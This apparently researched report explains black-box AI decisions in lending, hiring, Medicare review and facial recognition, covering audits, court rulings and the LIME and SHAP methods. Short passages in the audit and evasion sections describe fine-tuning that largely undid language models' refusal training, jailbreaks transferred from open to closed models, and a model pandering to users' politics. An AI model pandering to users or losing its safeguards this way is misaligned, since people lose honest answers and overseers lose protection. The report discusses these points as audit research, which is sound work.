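# Explaining Black-Box AI Decisions, and Whether People Can Understand the Explanations

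## Black-box decisions and the demand that they be explained

Organisations now use artificial intelligence to help decide who receives a medical procedure, who can borrow money, which job applicants a recruiter reads first and whom the police stop in the street. Many of these systems are black boxes, meaning that an observer may see the inputs and outputs but cannot read or follow the steps between them. The field of explainable AI tries to explain how such systems reach their decisions. Its name is fairly recent, but the concern is older. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) notes that MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, already had a substantial explanation component. Researchers still disagree about how fully anyone can explain a modern system, and about whether the people who receive the explanations can use them.

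### From past cases to a yes or no

Such a system is built around a model, a mathematical function that turns facts about a case into a number. These facts, such as an applicant's income or a patient's blood pressure, are called features. Engineers usually train the function rather than write it by hand. They choose a general form with adjustable numbers, collect past cases with known outcomes, and run a procedure that gradually changes the numbers until the function's outputs come close to those outcomes. Upstart, an American company that supplies lending models to banks, trained its personal-loan model on 104 million monthly repayment events. The model has more than 2,500 features. Some are raw facts, such as an applicant's reported savings, and others are combinations, such as those savings divided by the size of the loan.

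People choose which outcome the model should match. The personnel-software company Dayforce sells a tool that grades job applicants, and its *How Candidate Grades Are Determined* (2025) describes how the tool is trained. Past candidates whom the employer moved forward count as positive examples, and those declined before the interview stage count as negative ones. Training for a given job typically starts once there are 20 of each. To that extent, a high grade means that an applicant resembles people whom recruiters liked before. It does not show whether the applicant would do the job well, because the training examples do not record job performance.

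To turn a score into a decision, someone has to pick a threshold, the point on the scale where "no" becomes "yes". With *x* for the features, *f* for the model and *t* for the threshold, a lender approves the loan when *f(x)* ≥ *t*. A system can also have several thresholds. Workday, another seller of personnel software, scores how well existing workers' skills match their roles on a scale from 0 to 1, and labels the result "Low" up to 0.06, "Fair" up to 0.22, "Good" up to 0.45 and "Strong" above that. A worker can therefore be "Strong" with a score below 0.5. Setting a threshold is usually a policy choice, separate from training. A lender that raises its threshold will refuse more people without changing the model.

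How easily a person can read *f* depends on what kind of function it is. The simplest is a hand-written rule, such as "refuse anyone who missed a payment in the past year". A points table is longer but still readable. The German credit bureau SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a study of complaints by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score* explains that in March 2026 the bureau introduced a points-based score with twelve criteria, where the old one had drawn on some 250 data points. The total runs from 100 to 999, and SCHUFA publishes the points so that people can add up their own scores. Someone who has not applied for a current account or credit card in the past twelve months gets 117 points, while one application earns 82, two earn 44, and three or more earn nothing. Time at the current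 address earns between 0 and 94 points, and the payment record between 100 and 264. The points are based on statistics about past defaults, so a model can come from data and still be readable. Most lenders have yet to switch, though, and SCHUFA says around 25 percent of its corporate score customers use the new score.

A neural network is harder to read. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds up the results, passes the sum through a fixed curve and sends the output to the next layer. The Brazilian digital bank Nubank uses a network called nuFormer for credit decisions, and Nubank's *CTO details AI transformation strategy built on data* (2026) reports that it is live in the bank's largest credit segment in Brazil. Older models relied on features that engineers prepared by hand, but nuFormer takes in long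 sequences of the attributes of the transactions themselves. Nubank has built the infrastructure to train models with billions of weights on the histories of more than 100 million customers. An engineer could print every weight, but no single one stands for "moved house recently", and the effect of one input depends on the others. The same fact can therefore count against one applicant and hardly matter for another, whereas in SCHUFA's table going from no card applications to two lowers everyone's score by 73 points.

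### Who decides, who is affected and who checks

In January 2026 the US government began a pilot in six states, called WISeR, that requires advance approval for certain treatments under Medicare, the federal insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Six private companies review the requests with the help of AI. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that the pilot covers 13 services and describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who had for years driven two and a half hours each quarter for a spinal injection. On one of those trips he learned that he now needed approval first. The Medicare agency, CMS (2025), promised that licensed clinicians, not machines, would make every final refusal. It also bases part of the companies' pay on how much unnecessary or non-covered care they prevent. Critics cited in TechTarget's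 *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* call the tools proprietary black boxes and expect busy clinicians to defer to them. CMS supervises the companies, and within three months it had asked at least four of the six for information or plans to correct faults. Fu's *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it.

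In finance, more than 100 banks and credit unions use Upstart's models. In the last quarter of 2025, Upstart processed over 91% of the loans with no human involvement on its side. That figure covers only loans that borrowers received, so it doesn't show how refusals were decided. Each lender sets its own credit policy and appetite for risk, so the decision is the lender's even though Upstart built the model. Bank regulators examine the lenders. Upstart also tests its own models for bias and sends every lender the results each quarter.

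Responsibility is more contested in hiring. Workday's software grades applicants from A to D by how well their resumes fit the job description. Workday's *Concept* (2023), a page of its manual, suggests that recruiters use the grades to choose whom to review first, but warns that someone with a C or D might still suit the job. The company insists that its customers make the hiring decisions. Derek Mobley, who says that the software turned him down between 80 and 100 times, sued in 2023. ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* reports that a federal judge has let most of the bias claims go ahead, so a court is doing much of the checking. In November 2026 Workday asked the court not to let applicants proceed as a group, as Hoff reported in *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026),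 the company argued that for most of the more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim there was "no evidence" that its AI features had scored them. The judge has not ruled on this argument, but it suggests that rejected applicants may not know whether a model scored them, which they would need to know before asking for an explanation.

The security example comes from London, where the Metropolitan Police scan the faces of passers-by. Software converts each face into numbers and compares them with a watchlist of about 17,000 people. If a match is close enough, the software alerts officers, who decide whether to approach the person. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) reports the force's own count of more than 3 million faces scanned and 10 false alerts in the twelve months to September 2025. Nearly everyone scanned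 is therefore someone the police are not looking for. Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom officers detained in 2024 after a wrong match, challenged the practice in the High Court and lost in April 2026. The police say that the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the algorithm found no statistically significant bias, but others dispute that reading, as Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* notes. The force currently works under its own policy and what Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* calls a "patchwork" of general laws, though the government plans an independent regulator.

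### The demand, and the questions inside it

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) writes that neural networks perform better than older AI programs, which distilled the knowledge of human experts, but are harder to understand. Because the law regulates many of the fields that now use neural networks, he considers it desirable, and often a requirement, that systems explain how they reached their decisions, "particularly to show that they are bias free". Safety is another and perhaps weightier reason, he argues, because engineers who cannot find the cause of a failure will struggle to prevent the next one. The rest of the paper argues that advanced AI could not accurately explain some of its decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations it could give.

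Yampolskiy's sentence combines the question of how a system arrived at a decision with the question of whether the system is free of bias. The first is a factual question about a calculation, but the second requires a judgment that someone who knew every step of the calculation might still have to make. This difference is easy to miss because people use the word "explanation" for answers to at least four questions: which inputs mattered in this case, how the model works in general, whether the decision was justified, and what the person affected can do next.

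Different people tend to ask different questions about a system's decisions. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) observed that a builder wants to know whether the system works as intended, while a person affected by a decision asks whether it was fair or how to get a better result next time. They also distinguished between explaining how a trained model works in general and explaining how it behaved in one case. Martens and colleagues list five purposes of explanations, including getting people to accept a system and exposing its errors. These two purposes can conflict, and a company that wants its product adopted has a reason to favor acceptance.

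Justification is the question that people most easily mistake for one of the others. Martens and colleagues use credit as an example, distinguishing why the system refused me from why I am not creditworthy. The system may rely on proxies that predict default well but don't cause it. The Medicare pilot has the same gap on a larger scale. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country and found that spinal steroid injections had fallen by 15% and the other targeted services by 19.5%. Neprash said in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) that nobody can yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary".

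### One refused loan

Suppose a woman in Germany has 640 SCHUFA points and applies to a lender that rejects anyone with fewer than 700. (The lender, its threshold and her total are invented, but the points for each criterion are SCHUFA's.) She moved four months ago, so she gets none of the 94 points for a long-held address. She also took out two credit cards, some months apart, for which she gets 44 of a possible 117 points.

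The lender might tell her only that the move and the cards counted against her. She would then know which inputs mattered, but not what a third card would do or how the score treats her neighbour. Or she might read all twelve rows of the published table and learn how the model works in general, but she could not tell where she lost points until she saw her SCHUFA file. That file can be hard to correct. One consumer in vzbv's study wanted SCHUFA to correct the recorded age of an address. The bureau asked for an official certificate, which the consumer would have to pay for, and did not disclose the source of the entry.

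Even with both the table and the file, she could still think the refusal wrong. Another consumer in the same study asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" SCHUFA answers that people who have lived only a short time at an address have payment difficulties more often. That accounts for the row in the table, but it does not establish that the link is strong enough to justify a refusal, or that a lender ought to penalise anyone for moving. A man with more than €300,000 in readily available money and no debts complained of a score of 695, which this lender would also reject. vzbv chose especially striking cases from three months of advice work, so they cannot show how common such grievances are, but they do show that people can have a readable score and still dispute it. Conversely, an examiner with years of repayment records might establish that lending to people with scores like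 hers loses money, without ever learning which inputs produced the scores.

She can be advised on what to do next without any of this. Within a year both card applications will drop out of the twelve-month window, which will restore 73 points and, if nothing else gets worse, raise her score to 713. Advice to take out no more cards and apply again in a year is enough for her to act on, even if she never hears why. Knowing that the move counted against her is less useful, because there is little she can do about it except stay where she is.

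Each of these answers is useful to her only if it is true and she can understand it, and an answer can meet one condition without the other. The lender could send her the output of a technical method that scores how much each feature contributed to the refusal, to three decimal places. Every figure might be right and she might still not understand them. Martens and colleagues use such a printout, sent to a lay applicant, as an example of a bad explanation. Or the lender could write that her employment was too unstable. She would understand that at once, but employment is not among the twelve criteria. If she believes the letter, she may spend the year staying in a job she dislikes, take out a third card in the meantime, and be refused again.

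## Why opaque decisions are hard to audit and correct

The applicant whose lender blamed her employment could have caught the falsehood by checking the letter against SCHUFA's published table. She could not have done so if the lender had used a secret points table or a neural network. Publishing the secret table would solve this problem because she could read it, but she would learn little from a published network.

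### Secrecy, training and complexity

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or government hides how its system works to protect a product or to stop people from gaming it. The second is lack of technical training, since most people cannot read code. The third is complexity. A model may combine so many inputs in so many ways that even specialists with full access to it cannot follow how it reaches a result.

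A model can be opaque because it is secret, because people lack the training to read it, or because it is too complex, and each cause needs a different remedy. The owner can end secrecy by disclosing the model to everyone or to an inspector. People without technical training gain nothing from the disclosure until they learn to read it or find an expert to interpret it. If the model is too complex even for experts to follow, the options are to build a simpler one, study the complex one with special research methods, or test what it does without trying to follow its steps.

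Publishing code, as people often demand, addresses only secrecy, and often only part of it. The program that trains a neural network is mostly repeated arithmetic. Two lenders could run the same program on different customers' records and get models that disagree, because the models would have different weights, the numbers set during training. If a lender published the weights too, nothing would be secret, but a lay applicant could not read the files, and an engineer could run the model but not explain why it had refused her. SCHUFA both published how its score is calculated and simplified the score, so that readers of its table need neither an engineer nor a computer.

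Whether a system counts as a black box depends partly on who needs the explanation. Reed, Grieman and Early (2021), in *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*, argue that what matters for the law is whether the person entitled to an explanation can understand it. A system that a developer can explain only to another developer is still a black box to everyone else. They also describe systems whose rules can be read but which are still opaque in practice. For example, a computer can generate a set of if-then rules by combining existing ones and keeping the new rules that perform better. Anyone could trace a decision through these rules, but no human reasoning lies behind them, and there may be too many for a person to take in.

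### Three levels of audit

An audit is a structured check of a system by someone other than the team that built it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by what the auditor can access. With the least access, the auditor can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Owners who allow more access also share documents and training data, or let the auditor inspect the model itself.

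An auditor can learn a good deal from a model's outputs alone. With a lending model, the auditor can submit thousands of invented applications, change one item at a time and note which changes turn an approval into a rejection. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this kind of access is the minimum for any informative audit. The method works on every type of model, and an auditor can use it before a system goes into service. The auditor can also repeat a test as often as needed, whereas a loan officer would tire of the same application with a different postcode and might remember the last one. If the owner has provided the same version that customers get, the results also show what the system does, which may differ from what its documentation describes.

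Output testing cannot cover every possible input. Even if each of the 2,500 or so features in Upstart's loan model could take only two values, the number of possible applicants would have 753 digits. Auditors must therefore test a sample, which reflects what they thought to look for. As Casper and colleagues point out, no finite number of queries can prove that a fault is absent without further assumptions about the model. Developers who know the test cases in advance can also correct the model's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. And an auditor who sees only final outputs cannot distinguish the model's behavior from the effect of a filter applied afterward, so a filter that catches most bad outputs can hide how often the model produces them.

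Training data and internal documents help an auditor trace a fault to its source. An auditor who saw only the grades from Dayforce's hiring tool could not know that its positive examples were people whom recruiters had moved forward. With the records, the auditor could ask who those recruiters were and whom they had passed over. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used training sets and found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier checks had missed. The results of a developer's own tests are also useful, because outside auditors can then focus on what the developer did not try. However, training data show only what a model could have learned, and the model may have picked up only some of it.

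Access to the internals means seeing the weights, the numbers that pass between units when the model handles a case, and the gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if one input or weight changed slightly. With gradients an auditor can work out which small change is likely to flip a decision, where an auditor with outputs alone would have to guess and try again. Internals can also give evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who suspects that a language model panders to its users' politics. From outputs, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. From internals, the auditor can train a second, simpler model to guess the user's politics from the numbers inside the first. If it cannot, the first model probably isn't holding the information in a usable form, and so is unlikely to be acting on it. (The second model might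 also just be too weak to find it.)

White-box access, as Casper and colleagues call it, lets an auditor see a system's internals but does not make those complex internals comprehensible. They acknowledge that the methods for interpreting internals are imperfect, and that researchers had thoroughly analyzed mainly networks that do simple tasks. White-box access still gives an auditor more to work with than outputs alone. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since one sets a minimum and the other argues that this minimum is too low for serious scrutiny.

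Owners who refuse deeper access usually say that the model might leak. Casper and colleagues answer that an auditor can study a model without taking a copy. The owner could run the auditor's programs on its own servers and return the results, or host auditors in a secure on-site room, as nuclear sites host inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Financial auditors already see confidential accounts under contracts and laws that punish disclosure. Companies have little reason to offer such arrangements voluntarily. In early 2024, the known outside audits of leading AI systems relied mainly on outputs, along with a few summary documents.

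### The asthma rule

To correct a fault, someone must find it, trace its cause, repair it without introducing another, and identify the people it has already harmed. A medical project from the mid-1990s shows how much the first steps can depend on the kind of model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, recounted and extended that project in 2015.

The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks did best. On one set of records, when a patient who had died was compared with one who had survived, the network gave the patient who had died the higher risk in 86% of cases. The figure was 77% for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each feature one weight and adds up the results. The researchers also tried a program that produced readable rules,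 and one rule was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

The rule matched the patient records. Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. But the model was meant to advise doctors before they chose a treatment. Doctors following the rule would have sent patients with asthma home, without the intensive care that had kept their death rate low.

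An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem. Researchers normally test a model on patients they held back from training, and the held-back patients with asthma had also received intensive care, so a model that learned the rule would have scored better. An auditor might have found the problem by entering the same patient with and without asthma and seeing that asthma lowered the predicted risk. The pneumonia records that Caruana and colleagues used had 46 features, few enough to test one by one in an afternoon. Their hospital readmissions data had 3,956 features, which form nearly eight million pairs, so an auditor would need some idea of where to look.

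To trace the cause, someone had to know how hospitals treat people with asthma, and that information was in neither the rule nor the model's outputs. The logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but after that it was simple to repair, because the researchers could change the asthma weight from negative to positive or set it to zero.

The researchers could also have repaired the neural network, but each method had a drawback. If they retrained it without any asthma patients, it would learn nothing about them. If they deleted the asthma feature, it might recover much of the same information from related features such as wheezing. If they relabeled every asthma patient as having died, it would learn to treat intensive care and death as the same thing. They chose the less accurate model, which they could check. They rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned,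 rather than because of asthma. If pregnant women had also received prompt and aggressive care, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the project. The model adds up risk values from a separate graph for each feature and for a few pairs of features. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two that the original project had not recognised: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspected the same cause and wanted to investigate before changing anything. The original team had missed these patterns even though it also had readable models, so such models make errors easier to find but don't ensure that anyone finds them. The newer model scored slightly above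 every other method the researchers compared on these records, but they did not include neural networks, and the result does not settle whether readable models are less accurate in general.

In slides for a talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, Caruana (2022) added that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they actually receive, and patients with asthma do die less often under that care. The same row of the model is therefore correct for one user and dangerous for another. An auditor who has the model and all its data cannot tell whether the row is correct or dangerous without knowing what the model is for.

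When engineers cannot find the cause of a model's errors, they usually train it further on the cases it got wrong. Casper and colleagues warn that this may suppress the errors without removing their cause, and may create new ones. They cite language models that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Other researchers almost entirely undid that training by training the models further on a small number of harmful examples, which suggests that the original training had left the models' ability to produce harmful responses largely intact.

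### Faces, watchlists and alerts

The pneumonia researchers caught the rule before any patient was treated on its advice, so they had no harmed patients to trace, and nobody involved had a reason to hide the rule. Security systems are harder to audit and correct because they act on people before anyone checks the result, and their operators often withhold reasons, since the person asking may be the person they are trying to catch.

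Facial recognition shows what can happen when an error goes unnoticed. The software compares an image of a suspect with a large collection of photographs and returns the closest faces, even if the culprit isn't in the collection. At a hypothetical error rate of one false match per million comparisons, a search of 30 million photographs would still return about 30 wrong people. At its peak, a system run by a Florida sheriff's office gave police access to tens of millions of mug shots and driving-licence photographs. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reports that the system listed Robert Dillon as a possible match for a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. His lawyers say that the officers tried to confirm the match and ignored evidence that would have cleared him. Police arrested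 him in August 2024, and the case later collapsed.

Other cases follow the same pattern. Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. In Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, her lawyers allege that a Fargo detective sought the warrant without any evidence to corroborate the facial recognition match. According to the same lawsuit, as reported in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. In Reno, casino software reportedly matched Jason Killinger with "100 percent certainty" to a man the casino had banned. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that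 Killinger produced several identity documents in his own name, but the officer suspected a conspiracy involving the state's motor vehicle department and arrested him anyway. The officer has since testified that the arrest should never have happened.

Knowing how the software compared the faces would not have helped these people much. Ordinary evidence from outside the model, such as a driving licence or proof of where they had been, would have cleared them, but they lacked an investigator willing to look at it. A federal judge in Kentucky took a similar view in November 2026, in the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for check fraud. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling lets the suit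 go ahead but does not decide whether the detective is liable.

None of this shows how often police defer to a match. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a policing research group, put the number of known wrongful arrests in the United States at 16 or more by September 2026, but nobody knows how many searches police ran or how many mistakes went unrecorded. Reed and colleagues cite research from 1999 to argue that people do not automatically trust a computer over their own judgment. The two North Dakota police forces reached opposite conclusions from the same match, which suggests that local habits and rules matter a great deal.

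Correction most often stops short of finding the other people harmed. Dropping the charges against one person leaves the software, the photographs and the police routine unchanged. Killinger's lawyers allege that Reno police made thousands of unlawful arrests based on face matches. Testing that allegation would require a record of which arrests began with a match and what other evidence the officers had. Nate Freed-Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union says that some police deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI. Without notes, a wrongly arrested person may never learn that a match was involved, and auditors will be unable to count the arrests that began with one.

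Errors can also come from the watchlist itself. Face-matching software may identify a person correctly but alert officers to an entry that should not exist, perhaps because a warrant has lapsed or a clerk attached it to the wrong name. Testing the software would not reveal this error, so an auditor would have to examine who put people on the list, on what grounds, and how people get off it.

Mistaken fraud flags range from easy to very hard to correct. When a bank's software blocks a card payment, the bank can message the customer to ask whether the payment was genuine. The customer knows the answer, so a mistake can be corrected in a minute. If the software flags the customer as a possible fraudster, the bank can't rely on the customer's answer, and it has a reason to say as little as possible about what triggered the flag.

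Analysts who defend computer networks may see everything their detection software holds, so if they can't tell why it raised an alert, the cause is complexity rather than secrecy. In an invented example, a network records ten million events a day, 20 of them part of an attack, and the software flags 95% of the attack events and one in 10,000 harmless ones. The analysts will receive about 1,000 false alerts and 19 true ones. A risk score alone gives them nowhere to start. An alert that lists logins to one account from two countries within ten minutes gives them a fact to check, and they can dismiss it quickly if the employee was using a service that disguises her location.

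### The passenger-records judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has considered how opacity affects a person's chance of challenging a security decision. Under an EU directive, airlines send each country's passenger information unit the booking records of people who fly into or out of the EU. The unit's computers compare the records with databases of wanted persons and with criteria set in advance. A person at the unit reviews each positive match before anything goes to the police. The court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), describes how a Belgian human rights association sued in 2017 to annul the Belgian law that implemented the system.

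In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld the directive but read it narrowly. The court noted that human reviewers in 2018 and 2019 had found the automated matches wrong for at least five in six of the people identified, but it reasoned that the system could still serve its purpose as long as the human review worked properly. Reviewers must therefore have clear and objective criteria for judging a match, and the unit must keep records of its processing, including the reviews. The unit may not pass on a match if it gives no reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime, or if there is reason to think the result is discriminatory.

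The ruling on machine learning follows from that reliance on people. The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, and the court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. Apart from the wording, the court reasoned that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had produced a match. A reviewer could then review only the fact of the match, and the passenger might lose the right to an effective judicial remedy, because nobody can show that a result was discriminatory without some way to find out what it was based on.

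The exact scope of the prohibition is debatable, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary. The wording may not cover a network that engineers train once, test and then freeze, because such a network does not change its own criteria. But a frozen network can be just as hard to understand as one that keeps learning, and a passenger it flags would be no better able to contest the result. Courts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same system, depending on whether they followed the ban's wording or the concern about opacity behind it.

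### Do explanations help people to evade detection?

Those who favour withholding reasons argue that a screening system picks people out by features that are more common among offenders. Once offenders learn these features, they can alter the ones that are easily changed, such as how early they book a flight or how they pay for it, and carry on with their plans. The system will then catch fewer offenders, and because honest travellers will not adapt, a larger share of the people it stops will be innocent. Vague explanations do not fully protect against this, because someone who collects enough of them may be able to work out the criteria.

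Technical evidence supports part of this. Casper and colleagues report that attackers who can see inside an image-recognition model find inputs that fool it far more effectively than attackers who can only query it. But their survey suggests that secrecy protects less than its defenders hope. People developed several of the most effective attacks on closed language models using openly available models, then found that the attacks worked on the closed ones too. A smuggling ring could probe a border system in a similar way, by sending people through with different kinds of booking and seeing whom officers stop.

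The risk of revealing a feature also depends on how easily people can change it. Booking habits are easy to change, so revealing that they matter could help people evade detection. A face is much harder to change, and telling a man that police arrested him because of a face match gives criminals no information that isn't already public. Sometimes adaptation is even welcome, as when a borrower learns that missed payments lower his score and becomes a better credit risk by paying on time. The argument for secrecy supports withholding particular criteria, but not hiding that a system was used or what the person is supposed to have done.

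Closed review can protect those criteria while still letting someone check them. A judge or an independent inspector examines the system in private, perhaps under the arrangements that Casper and colleagues propose for commercial auditors, and the person affected never sees the sensitive part. The EU court went further and set different levels of disclosure for different people. During the administrative stage, the authorities need not show a passenger the criteria or the program, but they must enable the passenger to understand how these work well enough to decide whether to sue. Once the case is in court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program works. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk. Data protection officers have access to the criteria and databases throughout, even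 if no one complains.

Under this scheme, an agency will struggle to explain how its criteria work without revealing them, and the CJEU gave no example of how to do so. Closed review also deals only with secrecy. A judge without technical training will need an expert, and if the system is a large neural network, the expert may be unable to say why it flagged a particular passenger. The judge then has full access but still cannot test the reason for the decision, which is the situation the CJEU feared when it ruled on self-learning systems.

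Another weakness of a closed hearing is that it excludes the person most likely to spot a factual mistake. Prosecutors dropped the case against Osorio after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the check. To show this, he had to know which check, which bank and what time. The police could have told him all three without revealing anything about how their software compares faces.

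## How explanations of a model's decisions are produced

An expert who cannot follow a network's arithmetic can still change the facts of a case and see how the output changes. Most methods for explaining single decisions automate this process. They produce a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure generates after the decision and which does not make the model itself any easier to read. The alternative is an interpretable model, which is simple enough to read directly, like SCHUFA's table.

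The methods are easier to compare with an example. A hypothetical lender uses a model to score applicants from 0 to 100 based on two facts about them, and approves anyone who scores 35 or more.

| | Few recent credit applications | Many recent credit applications |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 100 | 20 |
| Low income | 40 | 40 |

A quarter of all applicants fall into each cell, so the average score is 50. One applicant has a high income and many recent credit applications, so she scores 20 and the lender turns her down. Perhaps the lender's records showed that well-paid people who suddenly seek a lot of credit are often in trouble. Her score can be explained without a special method because the whole model fits into four cells. Post-hoc methods are for models like Upstart's, whose 2,500 features would need a table too large to print.

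### LIME: a simple model around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a method called LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave almost like a simple sum for cases that closely resemble one applicant, just as a curved surface looks nearly flat from close up. It is "model-agnostic", meaning that it works on any model, because it only needs to run the model.

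LIME first describes the case in parts that a person would recognise, such as the words in an email or the patches of a photograph. It then makes thousands of copies with random parts removed and runs the model on each. Copies that stay close to the original get more weight. Finally, LIME fits a linear model, which gives each part one number and adds the numbers up, to the outputs of the black box. Those numbers are the explanation. With *f* for the black box, *g* for the linear model and *z* for a copy, LIME looks for the *g* that minimises

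Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

while using no more than a set number of parts. The weight π(*z*) equals exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. On a laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds and 5,000 copies to explain one output of a model made of 1,000 decision trees. An image network took about ten minutes.

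The width of the neighbourhood can change LIME's explanation. Suppose LIME runs the invented lender's model on all four kinds of applicant. If all four count equally, the best linear fit adds 20 points for a high income. If the neighbourhood is so narrow that the applicant who differs in both facts hardly counts, the fit subtracts 20 points instead. Neither fit is a mistake, because a high income helps applicants on average but hurts those with many recent applications. An applicant who receives only one number cannot tell which of these effects it describes.

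*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that random sampling adds further uncertainty. The choice of parts also limits what an explanation can show. Ribeiro and colleagues note that no list of patches can explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the colour runs through all of them. They also concede that a model's behaviour near a case may be too nonlinear for any linear fit to be faithful. They suggest measuring how well the fit matches the model's outputs on the sampled copies and showing the user the result.

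### SHAP: an average over all orders

Another way to assign credit uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing joint winnings among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies this rule to models in a method called SHAP. The features are the players, and the winnings are the gap between this person's score and the average score.

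SHAP uses the expected score when only some of the facts are known. This score, *v*(*S*), is the model's average output when the features in the set *S* have the applicant's values and the others vary. For the refused applicant, it is 50 when nothing is known, 60 when only her high income is known (midway between 100 and 20), 30 when only her many applications are known (midway between 20 and 40), and 20 when both are known. SHAP adds the facts in every possible order, records how much each fact changes the expected score, and averages each fact's changes over all the orders.

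| Order | Change credited to income | Change credited to applications |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 60 − 50 = +10 | 20 − 60 = −40 |
| Applications first | 20 − 30 = −10 | 30 − 50 = −20 |
| Average | 0 | −30 |

Income therefore gets ½[(60 − 50) + (20 − 30)] = 0, and applications get −30. The shares add up correctly, since 50 + 0 − 30 = 20. But learning her income raised the expected score by ten points in one order and lowered it by ten in the other, so the two changes cancelled in the average. The model still used her income, even though its share is zero. With a low income and the same applications, she would have scored 40, and the lender would have approved her.

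For *n* features, the share of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in the set. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two features it is always ½.

Lundberg and Lee defend this rule because it guarantees three things. The shares add up to the model's output. A feature that is absent from the simplified description of the case gets a share of zero. If engineers change the model so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its share does not fall. Among methods that explain a score as a sum of shares, only Shapley values meet all three conditions. With its usual settings, LIME fails at least one of them, but Lundberg and Lee found a different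 weighting of the copies that makes LIME's regression return Shapley values. This weighting gives the most weight to copies with almost all or almost none of the features known.

Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. SCHUFA's twelve criteria form 4,096 sets, and each additional criterion doubles the number. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Software therefore estimates the shares from a sample of sets, or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model, such as those built from decision trees.

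The provider must also decide how the unknown features should vary. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes two common choices. If only an applicant's age, 22, is known, the software can average over the credit histories of other 22-year-olds or over those of all applicants. The first method can give a share to a feature the model never uses, if that feature is correlated with one it does use. The second runs the model on impossible applicants, such as 22-year-olds with thirty years of credit history. Two honest providers can therefore send the same applicant different numbers. In the invented example, the choice makes no difference because income and applications are unrelated.

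SHAP is easiest to interpret for models that add up a value for each feature, which is also where people need it least. In these models, if the average covers everyone, each feature's share is the person's own value minus the average value. For example, if SCHUFA's customers averaged 90 points for card applications (an invented figure), someone with 44 points would get a share of −46, which she could work out from the published table.

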